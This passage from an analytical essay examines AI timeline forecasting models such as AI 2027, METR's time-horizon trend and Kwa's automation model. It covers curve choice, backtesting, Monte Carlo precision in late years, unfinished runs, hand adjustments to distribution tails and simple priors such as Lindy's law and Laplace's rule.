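| The fast exponential growth of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
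| Growth levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | Never | Never |

A Monte Carlo simulation built on one of these rows would show only the uncertainty within that row. The AI 2027 model mixed several kinds of growth but put no weight on a curve that levels off.

Later measurements have narrowed the choice. AI systems didn't reach a horizon of 1.5 months in mid-2026, so the first two curves were too fast. The long-run exponential now looks too slow. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025. A year later, the horizon would have been about 50 minutes at the long-run doubling time of 7 months, or 2.7 hours at a doubling time of 3.5 months. METR estimated that Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50 percent success, which suggests 2 to 3 hours at 80 percent.

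That fits the fast exponential well, but the margin of error on the Opus estimate is wide, and a gently accelerating curve could pass through nearly the same point. The last row is also consistent with the data, because a curve that levels off at 10 hours would still look exponential at 2 or 3 hours. The 10-hour limit is only an example titotal chose.

Curves that level off caused a similar problem in the other AI 2027 model. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to AI scores on RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks, to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human score. They assumed that AI scores would level off at 2.0. When titotal let the data determine the ceiling, the fitted curve was already close to its maximum. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach 1.5. The team had tested ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and found little difference, but all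 of these were above 1.5.

The fitted curve also influenced the simulation less than readers might have expected. It put the date between early 2026 and early 2027, but Lifland entered a range of September 2025 to January 2031 into the model. In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the team points out that the original write-up gave these adjusted forecasts, but accepts that it should have explained them more clearly.

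### Why past data can't test the feedback loop

Modellers can choose between models by backtesting them, which means starting each simulation at a past date and comparing its output with what happened next. Kwa would like to backtest his model but thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

In his equations, if AI can do 5 percent of research tasks and α is 0.2, automation speeds up software progress by a factor of (1/0.95)^0.2, or about 1.01. A model without the feedback loop would therefore make almost the same predictions about those years, and nobody can measure software progress accurately enough to detect a 1 percent difference. But when AI can do 99 percent of tasks, the same equation speeds up progress by a factor of 2.5.

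Kwa has suggested a more limited check, based on how quickly automation rose during 2025. Suppose AI could do 20 percent of research tasks at the start of that year and 37.5 percent at the end. The odds (the share AI can do divided by the share it can't) rose from 0.25 to 0.6, a factor of 2.4. In his model, the odds keep growing by the same factor each year if effective compute grows steadily. Reaching 99 percent means reaching odds of 99:

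ln(99 / 0.6) / ln(2.4) ≈ 5.8 years

That gives a date in late 2031, close to his model's median. But if AI could already do 30 percent of tasks at the start of 2025, the odds grew by a factor of only 1.4, and the answer becomes 15 years, or early 2041. The share of tasks AI could do in 2025 is largely a guess, so the check can't yet distinguish between these dates. A few more years of good uplift measurements would make the check much more useful.

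The AI Futures team also doubts that backtests should be given much weight at present. METR's trend combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and the team thinks the shortest tasks are of little use for judging modern systems. Running a model backwards can still expose mistakes, as it did with the interpolation bug.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

Titotal concludes from many of these problems that people shouldn't base important decisions on such models. In physics, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone relies on it, and in titotal's view the AI 2027 model had neither. Its graphs and code could still make its dates look rigorous, especially next to a compelling story. Titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty and declined to publish an alternative forecast because precise dates would encourage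 overconfidence.

The team responds that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over a whole career. Both ignoring AGI and avoiding every long commitment involve assumptions about how soon it will arrive. A person who puts the chance of AGI during law school at 10 percent can at least ask whether that is high enough to change the decision. The team also favours plans that allow for extreme uncertainty, but argues that this advice is hard to apply without some probabilities. A person would plan very differently if AGI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years than if it had a substantial chance of arriving in the next five.

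There is less evidence that models make forecasts more accurate. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. But Lifland thinks his intuitive date for the superhuman coder has held up better than his first model's date.

A model's forecast can also reflect what the modeller already believed. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards parameters that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he chose his.

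A stronger argument for these models is that others can inspect and correct them. The team published its code and offered to pay for corrections, and titotal and Peter Johnson each received $500. Their criticisms led to most of the changes that moved Lifland's median by more than two years. Critics couldn't have found the interpolation bug in a forecast that gave only a date and a general impression. A published model also makes predictions about the years before a milestone, which people can check while there is still time to change their plans.

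Openness doesn't fully answer titotal's concern about readers who saw the forecast before the corrections. The timelines forecast had no explicit warning about how much it relied on intuition until the team added one after the critique. Someone like Lifland's law student can test a decision against several models. If the student would make the same choice whether the chance of AGI during law school is 5 or 20 percent, the disagreement between those models doesn't matter much. If not, the student has to decide which assumptions to believe, and more runs of the same simulation won't help with that.

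## What can the model say about the far-future years?

Most runs of a typical simulation reach their milestones within a decade or two, but the charts often continue to 2060 or 2100. Few runs reach a milestone that late, so the estimates for those years are imprecise. Running the simulation more times makes them more precise, but they still depend on assumptions about decades for which nobody has evidence.

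### Too few runs in each year

Suppose 300 of 10,000 runs reach a milestone between 2060 and 2100, an average of 7.5 a year. Counts of rare, independent events typically differ from their average by about its square root, here 2.7. A chart with one bar for each year might show 11 arrivals in 2074 and 5 in 2075 even if the milestone is equally likely in both years. Grouping several years into each bar reduces the problem.

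| Width of each bar | Average number of runs | Typical error | Error as a share of the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.5 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 10 years | 75 | 8.7 | 12% |
| 40 years | 300 | 17 | 6% |

A modeller who wants yearly bars as precise as the ten-year ones needs 100,000 runs.

Late percentiles are also less precise than medians. If a share *p* of N runs arrives by a certain date, and a share *d* arrives in each year around it, the typical error in that date is

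error in years ≈ √(p(1 − p) / N) / d

In May 2025, Lifland used 5,000 simulations to measure how each revision changed the forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, and he warned that the changes in the medians weren't precise to within a month or two. With that many runs, the median has a standard error of just under a month if 10 percent of runs reach the milestone in each year around it. The 90th percentile has a standard error of 1.4 years if only 0.3 percent of runs reach the milestone in each year around it.

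### Which runs arrive late

Late runs differ from the rest because they occur only when the computer draws slow growth, a high threshold or both. This selection can be strong in the time-horizon version of the AI 2027 model because its inputs vary so much. The length of the first doubling had an 80 percent range of 2.5 to 9 months, and the range for Lifland's required horizon was very wide.

The table applies the doubling formulas to those ranges. It leaves out AI's help with research and the model's smaller adjustments, so it only approximates the full simulation.

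| Growth of the time horizon | Share of all runs | Chance of arriving after the start of 2045 | Share of the late runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 45% | Under 0.1% | Under 1% |
| Exponential | 45% | 2% | 23% |
| Subexponential | 10% | 35% | 77% |

In about 4.5 percent of all runs, the superhuman coder arrives after the start of 2045. Three quarters of those runs come from the case Lifland gave the least weight, in which he guessed that each doubling takes 10 percent longer than the last. The model's forecast for when a superhuman coder will arrive if none exists by 2045 therefore depends mainly on that guess. If he had treated the runs in that case as exponential, only 1.3 percent of all runs would have such late arrivals, and the median would move by only a few months.

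METR's model has a latest possible date for 99 percent automation, because Kwa's triangular distributions assign no probability to values outside their ranges. The slowest possible path starts with AI doing 25 percent of research tasks. It has a β of 1, a 1/v of 4.2, the lowest total returns to research inputs and the largest share of those returns going to labour. Running his equations with these values gives 99 percent automation around 2046, so the model assigns no probability to the milestone arriving after 2050. Kwa doesn't claim that a later arrival is impossible, since he makes exceptions for progress hitting a wall and for deliberate slowdowns.

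Even dates well before 2046 require unusual draws. If the distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, 4 percent of paths have a β above 0.9 and 10 percent have a 1/v above 3.6. Kwa draws the two independently, so only 0.4 percent of paths have both. His charts show 40 paths, and most sets of that size would contain no such path.

### Growth rates decades ahead

Modellers assume a slowdown around 2030, close to when the detailed evidence about inputs ends. The projections in *AI 2030* by Epoch AI and the OpenAI spending forecasts used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* both end in 2030. To run a simulation to 2060, the modeller has to assume another 30 years of inputs.

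The AI 2027 model assumed that compute would grow half as fast from 2029 onwards. A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* found this implausible because compute would still grow 2.35-fold every year. By 2050, it would be about 60 million times its level at the start of 2029. One of the forecasters replied that the growth rates were "quick guesses" that wouldn't affect the mode or median much, and agreed that such doubts were a reason for a long tail. This is a reasonable reply about the median, but it gives no reason to trust the model's dates for the 2040s.

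Kwa's schedule slows more gradually, with compute growth falling linearly from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold a year in 2058. The schedule has little effect on a typical path but a very large effect on the slowest. The table compares it with a version in which growth drops to 1.25-fold at the start of 2030.

| | Kwa's gradual slowdown | Immediate drop to 1.25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute, 2030 to 2045 | About 6,500-fold | 28-fold |
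| Path worked by hand earlier reaches 99 percent | End of 2032 | 2035 |
| Slowest possible path reaches 99 percent | Around 2046 | Late 2060s |

The same change to the compute schedule delays one path by less than three years and the other by about two decades. A modeller could find that the median barely responds to the schedule even though the tail depends almost entirely on it.

Some models also include ceilings on growth. In 2023, Epoch AI published an interactive model of transformative AI, which it defines as AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A run reaches this milestone when effective compute exceeds an estimated requirement. The model caps training budgets at a share of world output, with an 80 percent range of 0.0137 to 1.46 percent. It also caps the total improvement in algorithms since 2023, with a range from less than 200-fold to about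 a trillionfold.

The second range came from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Once a run gets close to its ceilings, it depends mostly on slow growth in the world economy and in hardware. The share of runs that have reached the milestone rises from 57 percent in 2030 to 85 percent in 2050, then by only 6 percentage points over the next 50 years. The late part of the curve mainly reflects where the staff thought the ceilings might be.

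Epoch AI warns that models of this kind can overstate the chance of a very late arrival. They extend past trends in investment, hardware and software without modelling the economic forces behind them. For example, better AI doesn't attract more investment or speed up research in this model, so neither effect can bring the arrival date forward in a slow run.

### Events that accumulate over time

A model that leaves out wars, regulation and pauses may be acceptable for the next three years, but the omission matters more the further ahead it forecasts. FutureSearch's forecasters added about a year to their overall forecast to account for problems the AI 2027 model leaves out. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* lists government intervention, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, companies running into trouble, and companies giving superhuman coders less than full priority among these problems.

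A single extra year can't represent a risk that recurs every year. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year of an event that stops AI development for decades. The chance that it has happened is 5 percent after 5 years and 22 percent after 25. Including this risk would make arrivals in the 2040s less likely than the simulation shows, and would make a much later arrival, or none at all, more likely.

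Discoveries have the opposite effect. At the illustrative rate of one paradigm change in ten years, the chance of at least one is 93 percent after 25 years. A run in which the horizon grows slowly until 2050, without anyone finding a better method, would be unusual. Such a run can still be right if new methods are rare or don't help much, but assuming slow growth is a much stronger claim over 25 years than over 5.

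These models also provide little information about the years after their last milestone. The final stage of the AI Futures Model ends as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave AGI a 94 percent chance of arriving by 2050, so most of his probability for that year is on worlds where the simulation has probably already reached superintelligence. The model's equations don't describe who controls the AI systems in those worlds, what happens to the economy, or whether people want the research to continue.

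### Runs that never finish

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and some runs won't have reached the milestone by then. Leaving them out makes the milestone look both earlier and more certain. Suppose ten runs stop after 20 years. Seven reach the milestone, in years 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12, and three don't reach it in that time. Leaving out those three moves the median from year 7 to year 5 and raises the apparent chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years from 70% to 100%.

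| Treatment of the three unfinished runs | Arrived by year 5 | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 57% | Year 5 | 5.7 years | Year 12 |
| Keep them as unfinished | 40% | Year 7 | Unknown | After year 20 |
| Pretend they arrive in year 20 | 40% | Year 7 | 10 years | Year 20 |

Only the second treatment accurately represents the simulation's results. Leaving out the unfinished runs gives a forecast that assumes the milestone will arrive within 20 years. The last treatment gives the right early probabilities but includes three dates that the simulation didn't produce. An unfinished run might reach the milestone in year 21, in year 200 or never, and we can't tell which from the simulation.

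Epoch AI's interactive model used the first treatment until January 2024. Its charts showed the distribution of dates on the condition that transformative AI arrived by 2100. Epoch AI then removed the condition, and 9 percent of runs now remain unfinished in 2100. Restoring the condition to the current results shows how much it matters:

P(by 2030, given arrival by 2100) = 57 / 91 ≈ 63%

P(by 2050, given arrival by 2100) = 85 / 91 ≈ 93%

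The 90th percentile changes far more. It is 2084 with the unfinished runs included. Without them, it is the date by which 90 percent of the finished runs have arrived, or 82 percent of all runs (0.90 × 0.91). That share arrives before 2050, so leaving out 9 percent of runs moves the 90th percentile more than three decades earlier.

A mean can be misleading even when the table beside it is clear. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a page of results from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, gives full automation of the economy an 89 percent chance of arriving before 2100. It correctly lists the 90th percentile as "≥ 2100", but it also gives a mean year of 2051.5, which must depend on how the calculation treated the 11 percent of runs that have no date. The other percentiles on the page imply a mean of roughly 2047 if those runs are left out and roughly 2053 if they all count as 2100. The published mean is closer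 to the second figure, so the calculation probably used 2100 for them. In that case, the true mean, if it exists, is later than 2051.5.

Stopping the simulation at 2100 can also make takeoffs look short. A run that automates 20 percent of the economy in 2090 yields a takeoff length only if it automates the rest in less than ten years. Calculating takeoff lengths only from runs that reach full automation therefore leaves out the slowest takeoffs, particularly among those that start late. In Davidson's results, at least 1 percent of runs pass the 20 percent mark before 2100 but don't reach full automation by then.

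Lifland and Jurkovic mostly avoided false precision by printing late percentiles as ">2050". Four days after publication, they corrected the end of Lifland's overall 80 percent range from "2050" to ">2050", which lowered his stated chance of a superhuman coder by 2050 from 90 percent to something less. The May 2025 revision printed dates for his two models, 2052 and 2095. Those dates are more informative about the simulations than ">2050", but they look more exact than the inputs justify.

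Kwa's charts use a different kind of cutoff, stopping each path when AI can do 99.9999 percent of research tasks because the calculation becomes numerically unstable beyond that point. A path must pass his 99 percent milestone before it reaches this cutoff, so the cutoff doesn't remove paths that reach the milestone late.

### How forecasters adjust the tail

The AI Futures Project runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but warns that reality is more likely to depart dramatically from the model the further it extrapolates. Its forecasters then change the late part of the distribution by hand.

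In December 2025, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder (AC) was about a year and a half later than the model's, but his 90th percentile was 23 years later, at 2085 instead of 2062. He was mainly allowing for unknown mistakes in the model and for the possibility that companies run short of useful training data. It makes sense to adjust the tail a lot for these reasons, since an overlooked obstacle could delay the AC by decades.

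The adjusted forecast gives each late year very little probability. It puts 40 percent between mid-2027 and mid-2032, or 8 percent a year, and another 40 percent between mid-2032 and 2085, or less than 0.8 percent a year on average. Shifting a few percentage points of probability to later years can therefore move the 90th percentile by many years. By August 2026, Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070, about 15 years earlier than in December, while his median had moved by only two or three years. The August figure leaves out government slowdowns, which the December one may have included.

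Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9 percent chance to "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6 percent chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. He presented both as rough figures, and the AI Futures Project's account includes no calculation that derives the 6 percent from the simulation.

Halstead found a way to carry his adjustment of the AC date through to later milestones. The AI Futures Project explains that he reweighted the simulation's runs to match his own distribution for the AC. The weight of a run is

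weight = his probability for that period / the model's probability for that period

| AC arrives | Model | Halstead | Weight of each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2030 | 70% | 60% | 0.86 |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | About 20% | 20% | About 1 |
| After January 2035 | Just over 10% | 20% | Almost 2 |

Reweighting keeps the link between late arrival and slow takeoff, which he would lose if he drew a new date for the AC. But it only counts each late run almost twice. If late runs have slow takeoffs because of the model's assumptions, the adjusted forecast contains nearly twice as many of those slow takeoffs, without any new reason to expect them.

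Halstead sets maximum takeoff lengths, which shorten many of the long takeoffs, and Lifland shortens his longest ones too. Both forecasters therefore assign more probability than the model to a late AC, and less to a long gap between AC and superintelligence.

### Estimates that don't use the model

For the distant future, a crude rule based on how long things last can be a useful comparison. The AI Futures Project cites Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted so far. A common mathematical version is

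P(lasts at least *x* more years) = t / (t + x)

where *t* is the trend's age. When *x* equals *t*, the probability is one half. METR's time-horizon trend went back almost seven years at the end of 2025, so the rule gives it an even chance of continuing until late 2032 and a 19 percent chance of lasting another 30 years. The forecasters draw the same conclusion in words: "We wouldn't dream of confidently extrapolating this trend for thirty years".

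Lindy's law estimates how long a trend will last, not when a milestone will be reached. If the trend ends in 2033, growth might then speed up or stop. The estimate also depends on which trend the forecaster chooses. Computer chips have been improving for more than half a century, so a forecaster who used hardware would expect the trend to last much longer. Lindy's law is therefore more useful for deciding when to stop relying on an extrapolation than for replacing it.

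Another approach starts from how long people have tried to build AGI without success. If they have failed for *n* years, the chance that they also fail for the next *m* years is

P(no success) = (k + n − 1) / (k + n + m − 1)

Here 1/k is the chance the forecaster would have given to success in the first year. Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula, sets *k* to 2. AI research began as a field in 1956, so *n* is 70, and the chance of no AGI by 2050 is 71/95, or 75 percent. But a *k* of 2 means AGI had a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year, which is absurd. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the chance of no AGI by 2050 is 94 percent.

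Davidson developed this idea into what he calls semi-informative priors, which use general knowledge about research fields to choose more sensible starting values. The approach leaves out, by design, how capable AI systems have become, so it would be a poor forecast on its own in 2026. It is useful because it doesn't rely on the simulation's assumptions about automation, thresholds or compute.

Giving such an estimate even a little weight can change the tail completely. Suppose a simulation gives a 2 percent chance of no AGI by 2050, Laplace's rule gives 75 percent, and a forecaster puts 90 percent of the weight on the simulation:

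0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 75% ≈ 9%

More than four fifths of that 9 percent comes from the rule given a tenth of the weight. Kokotajlo could therefore give his 6 percent and still be very confident in the simulation's near-term dates. The 6 percent mostly reflects how likely he thinks it is that something fundamental in his picture of AI is wrong.

Disagreement between forecasters is another reason for a broad distribution. If informed people with the same evidence reach very different dates, each should take seriously the possibility that another is right. In the August 2026 forecasts, Halstead gives a 10 percent chance of no AC by January 2050, and Lifland gives a higher one. Someone who trusts Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland equally should therefore put the chance at 7 percent or more, even if Kokotajlo puts it at zero.

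A small probability of a late date can matter to someone planning a long project. Suppose a training programme will pay off in January 2035 only if no AC exists by then. On Halstead's figures, it has a 20 percent chance of being useful, so it would have to do five times as much good to match an alternative that is certain to work now. Founding an institution or a research field could plausibly meet that standard, although many ordinary projects wouldn't. The planner needs only the total chance of a late arrival for this calculation, and doesn't have to know whether 2061 is more likely than 2062.
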